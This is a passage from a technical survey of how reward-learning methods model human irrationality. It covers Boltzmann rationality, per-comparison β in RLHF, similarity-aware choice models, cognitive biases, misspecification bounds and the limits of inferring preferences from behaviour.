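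Inconsistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so giving them a lower β would make the learned reward stricter as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They leave open whether this would produce a better reward function.

### A separate β for each answer

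Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for every comparison. They are concerned with errors such as the one in the Linda problem, a classic psychology experiment. After reading that Linda was a politically active student, most people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model acts as the judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a bias of this kind. The method then sets

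β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so an answer with D = 0.3 got a β of 0.95 and an answer with D = 0.5 got 0.05.

That experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues turned each case into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, and created artificial labels in which the biased answer won 75% of the time. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and tested the language model on 2,900 new questions. The language model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. When they kept β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, it gave the sound answer about 2% of the time.

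A short calculation shows why every fixed β fails. Let d be the reward of the sound answer minus the reward of the biased one. With three biased labels for each sound one, training minimises

3 log(1 + exp(βd)) + log(1 + exp(−βd)).

The loss is lowest when the choice model gives the sound answer a 25% chance of winning. At that point βd = −ln 3, or about −1.1, where d is the sound answer's reward minus the biased answer's. So d is −1.1 at β = 1 and −11 at β = 0.1. Changing β scales the preference for the biased answer but cannot reverse it. The language model then gives the sound answer far less than 25% of the time, because its training rewards it for picking whichever answer scores higher rather than for matching how often annotators chose each one.

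If the sound labels have coefficient β₁ and the biased labels have β₂, then at d = 0 the sound label pushes d up with a force of β₁/2, and the three biased labels together push it down with 3β₂/2. The sound answer therefore gets the higher reward only if β₁ is more than three times β₂. With the values of 0.95 and 0.05 above, the ratio is about 20, and d settles at about 2.6 in favour of the sound answer.

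The calculation also explains two other results. Choosing β at random for each comparison did no better than fixing it, because sound labels did not get a higher β on average than biased ones. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues based β only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, so all the labels on a question shared the same β. The model then gave the sound answer only 9.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the answer the annotator chose.

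| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers with β = 1 | Sound answers with β set per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method gets worse as biased labels become more common, because the judge has to separate biased and unbiased labels more sharply. It also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Compared with a fixed β, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified correctly more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four biases where its accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases where it was systematically wrong, and reversing its scores for those.

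In this method, β serves more to filter answers than to describe the annotator. A β near zero describes someone who chooses at random, but a person who falls for the Linda problem predictably chooses the wrong answer. Lowering β reduces the influence of that answer without modelling why the person gave it.

These experiments used no human annotators, and every question had a sound answer that the researchers could check. Preference data for language models also include many comparisons about tone, politics or values, where a judge may mistake an unusual preference for a bias. Horter and colleagues worry that it is paternalistic to let a language model overrule people's explicit choices. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where psychologists have long shown that people reason badly. That is a good defence for the Linda problem, where the popular answer breaks a rule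 of probability, but it does not justify lowering β for opinions that the judge rates as unreasonable.

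## Human behaviour that no value of β describes

Some features of the Boltzmann model hold at every value of β. Each choice is independent of earlier ones. The model treats each option as separate, however closely it resembles another. And unless β is zero, the best option is the most likely. People's behaviour departs from all three, and researchers have proposed a different change to the model for each.

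### The same mistake every day

Suppose an observer knows that routes A, B and C are worth 4, 5 and 1, and sees someone take A four days in a row. At β = 1, the model still gives B a 72% probability on day five, because each day's choice is independent of the earlier ones when the rewards and β are fixed. Re-estimating β from the four choices barely helps, because even the best-fitting value gives A a probability of 36% and B 48%.

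Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to policies instead of single choices or paths. A policy here is a habit, such as taking A nine days in ten and B otherwise, and its probability is proportional to exp(β × its average reward). The observer updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so each day of A shifts probability towards habits that include a lot of A. Suppose β = 1 and every mixture of the three routes is equally plausible before reward is considered. The model initially gives A a 35% chance and B 46%. After four days of A, it gives A 73%. This result depends considerably on the starting assumption. Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments used one that favours firm habits, which would raise the figure for A to 92%.

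Longer tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns each random input into a different policy. The training rewards both policies that score well and variety among them. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated runs of these policies to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing, even though it was given the game's rewards. The policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained to imitate other people in the same kitchens, although its only human data came from the current game, which lasted under three minutes. Its advantage over the Boltzmann model came from players who repeated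 the same poor move whenever they returned to the same position.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play with a simulated human. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving partners a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, so adapting to the individual can't explain the gain. Laidlaw and Dragan tested only cases where the reward was known, and they leave it to later work to show that the method helps when the reward has to be inferred.

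### Options that resemble one another

Suppose a walker can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the two paths are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. If a second path opens on the right, just as good and a few steps from the first, the model gives each path a third, so the chance of going right rises to two thirds. This happens at every β, because the rewards are equal. It follows from Luce's rule, which keeps the odds between the left path and the original right path even, whatever else becomes available. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out the problem in 1960.

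It matters more for robots than for shoppers choosing between brands, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, explain. Movements vary continuously, so a path across open space has many near-copies, while a path through a narrow gap has few. Their model, LESS, divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options:

P(a) ∝ exp(β r(a)) / Σ s(a, a′),

where s is 1 for identical options and falls towards zero as their features diverge. If the two right-hand paths count as identical, each has a total similarity of 2, their weights halve, and the left path keeps its 50%. If their similarity is only 0.5, the left path gets 43%.

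Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 77 people. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw two more good paths on the right, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. The sample was small (41% is 15 people), and the test somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats the first group's 47.5% as exact. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths over the others.

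Similar options also distort what a robot learns from a demonstration. If a demonstrated path has many near-copies, these good alternatives lower its probability under the true reward, so a robot using the Boltzmann model learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a path with few near-copies. In practice, a robot compares the demonstration with a random sample of paths, so what it learns also depends on which paths are sampled. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug. When the aim was to avoid a laptop, LESS drew more consistent conclusions from a single demonstration with samples of up to 100 paths, but not with 300 or more. The study measured consistency rather than accuracy because nobody knew the participants' exact rewards.

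LESS also requires measuring similarity by the features people notice. A robot that uses the wrong features may group together options that people see as distinct.

### Predictable biases

A person may also misjudge the options themselves. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe such errors as changes to the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) (r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)).

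The value V of a situation s is the immediate reward r plus the discount factor γ times the value of the next situation s′, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best action. People can get each part of the equation wrong in a different way.

| Part | Alteration | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Average that favours better actions | Boltzmann choice |
| Probabilities P | Exaggerate the likeliest outcomes | Illusion of control |
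| Probabilities P | Inflate the chance of good outcomes | Optimism |
| Reward r | Shrink large amounts and reweight losses | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future | Count mainly the larger of the two | Judging an experience by its peak |
| Discount γ | Lower it, or ignore everything after a few steps | Myopia |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs exactly, so any errors came from its model of the person. When it treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it could assign the true reward function a lower probability than it did before seeing any behaviour. In a separate grid example, a myopic person walks to a small reward nearby because she never considers the larger one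 further off. The learner infers that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

The size of this effect depends on the assumed β. A low enough β would have limited the damage, but the learner would have learned little. Changing the model of the person helped more. In many cases a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Even a learner that confused two kinds of myopia did better than one that ignored myopia.

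A bias can also make behaviour more informative, if the learner models it correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic who had one of four equally likely reward functions, each weighting speed differently. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same unless she cared a great deal about speed, when she left the road to overtake.

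| Planning horizon | Information gained about the reward | Similarity of inferred to true reward (maximum 1) | Performance when optimising the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Identifying one of four reward functions takes 1.386 units of information (ln 4). The short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied about half of that, as much as one yes-or-no answer, while the far-sighted driver's behaviour supplied almost none. The practical gain was smaller (last column).

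Ordinary Boltzmann noise can help for a similar reason. A person who sometimes errs reveals how much better the best route is, not just which route is best. In the random problems, every type of bias except loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. These benefits require an accurate model of the bias, and the study used only simulated people.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested a risk-aware model in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. Participants stacked cups with a robot, building either a safe tower that always earned 20 points or a risky one that earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time. The risky tower earned 21 points on average, so the Boltzmann model predicts that people will choose the safe tower at most 50% of the time, whatever the value of β. In the laboratory, people built the safe tower in 75% of trials. The risk-aware model first adjusts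 the points and probabilities using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people perceive gains, losses and risks, and then applies the Boltzmann formula. A robot using this model got in people's way less and finished sooner than one using the ordinary Boltzmann model, although only ten people took part.

### How accurate the model of the person must be

No model of a person will be exact, so the value of better models depends on how much harm a small remaining error does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that the harm can be large. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes in every situation, but whose reward parameters the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

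The construction adds spikes to the person's behaviour. In one example, she is a billion times more likely to choose actions in a tiny interval around the one the learner observed, but only if her reward has a particular unusual form. The interval can be narrow enough to leave the overall distribution of her actions almost unchanged. The observed action is then overwhelming evidence for the unusual reward, but a learner whose model omits the spike misses this evidence. Real people are unlikely to have such spikes at exactly the actions a learner happens to see.

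Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns her towards vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error,

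where the model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the model error reduces the bound on the reward error itself by only about 30%.

The bound is also useful only if c is not too small, and in the Boltzmann model c depends on β. For a choice between two options whose rewards differ by one unit, where p is the probability of choosing the better one, the curvature is β²p(1 − p). This is about 0.2 at β = 1, but only 0.0025 at β = 0.1 and 0.0045 at β = 10. It is small at low β because choices hardly respond to reward, and at high β because choices are nearly always the same and so give little information about the reward's size. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption fails in some simple navigation problems,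 and that a small error in the reward can still cause bad behaviour in an unfavourable environment.

To test the result on human behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers pooled the recordings, trained a policy to imitate them, and treated that policy as the true human. They then gave the learner a series of models, from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. The reward error fell as the model came closer to the imitation policy, with no sign that small model errors caused large reward errors. However, pooling may have averaged away individual quirks. The models also improved by mixing in more of the imitation policy, and researchers who don't know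 the true policy may improve their models less directly.

These results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, whose learners had large model errors. With two options and β = 10, the Boltzmann model assigns a probability of about 0.005% to a mistake that lowers reward by one unit. If a myopic person makes such mistakes regularly, the divergence is large and the bound allows the inferred reward to be very inaccurate. The model error is smaller when the type of bias is known but its strength is not, and Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type often led to much better inference.

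### Learning the biases from behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's biases and her goals. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns that reward into behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The same behaviour could come from a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex, one who wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, or one who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and plans so badly that she always gets the reverse of what she wants.

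The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that this makes the problem worse, because the reflex explanation is simpler than a realistic account of human goals and biases. A short program can build the reflex explanation from the behaviour itself, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. The account with both goals and planning reversed is about as long as the realistic one, because reversing them takes only a few extra instructions. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

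The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity. Rewards of −4, −5 and −1 with β = −1 predict the same walks as rewards of 4, 5 and 1 with β = 1. By convention β can't be negative, which rules out the reversed reading, but no record of walks could justify the convention. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree on who is acting irrationally. The cup-stacking study also relied on one, that points are the goal. Someone who accepts it can call the safe tower a mistake, but the choices alone don't show whether people misjudged the odds or disliked seeing a tower fall.

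In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with a few such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either she is close to optimal or the learner knows her reward in some of the tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate her planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce her behaviour. The people were simulated and had biases such as overconfidence and giving in to nearby temptations.

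Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. Better neural planners than those of 2019 would reduce this problem, but the learner would still need extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

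### People without settled preferences

Tan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality could supply the missing assumptions. On this view, many biases result from people making sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. The theory might rule out the reversed explanation, in which a person carefully pursues the opposite of her goals, because that would not be a sensible use of those resources. It would also give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that biases are good shortcuts for the environments in which humans evolved. They doubted that it would work in practice and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

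Tan and colleagues also object to the reward function itself. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which sometimes don't yield a ranking. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good, and a slightly higher income abroad would then not decide the choice. In the Boltzmann model, two options with equal rewards are equally likely, and any improvement to one makes it the more likely choice. No β can represent a missing comparison, because β only scales differences in reward, which the model assumes are defined for every pair of options.

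Some people are still discovering their preferences, like a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, shows that what an observer can recover depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero, the paper proves that the observer can in general learn only which option is best. For example, someone who always watches thrillers may dislike everything else or like all genres equally.

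The observer can learn more if the viewer makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach her true rewards. The observer can then estimate her rewards by counting how often she chooses each genre, taking logarithms and dividing by β. If the sum of her own errors grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks at roughly the same rate as hers, so a hundred times as many choices reduce it to about a tenth. The guarantee weakens when she rarely chooses some genre, which is typical at high β. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that her true rewards are fixed. If Tan and colleagues are right that people partly construct their preferences as they choose, some viewers may have no fixed rewards to discover.
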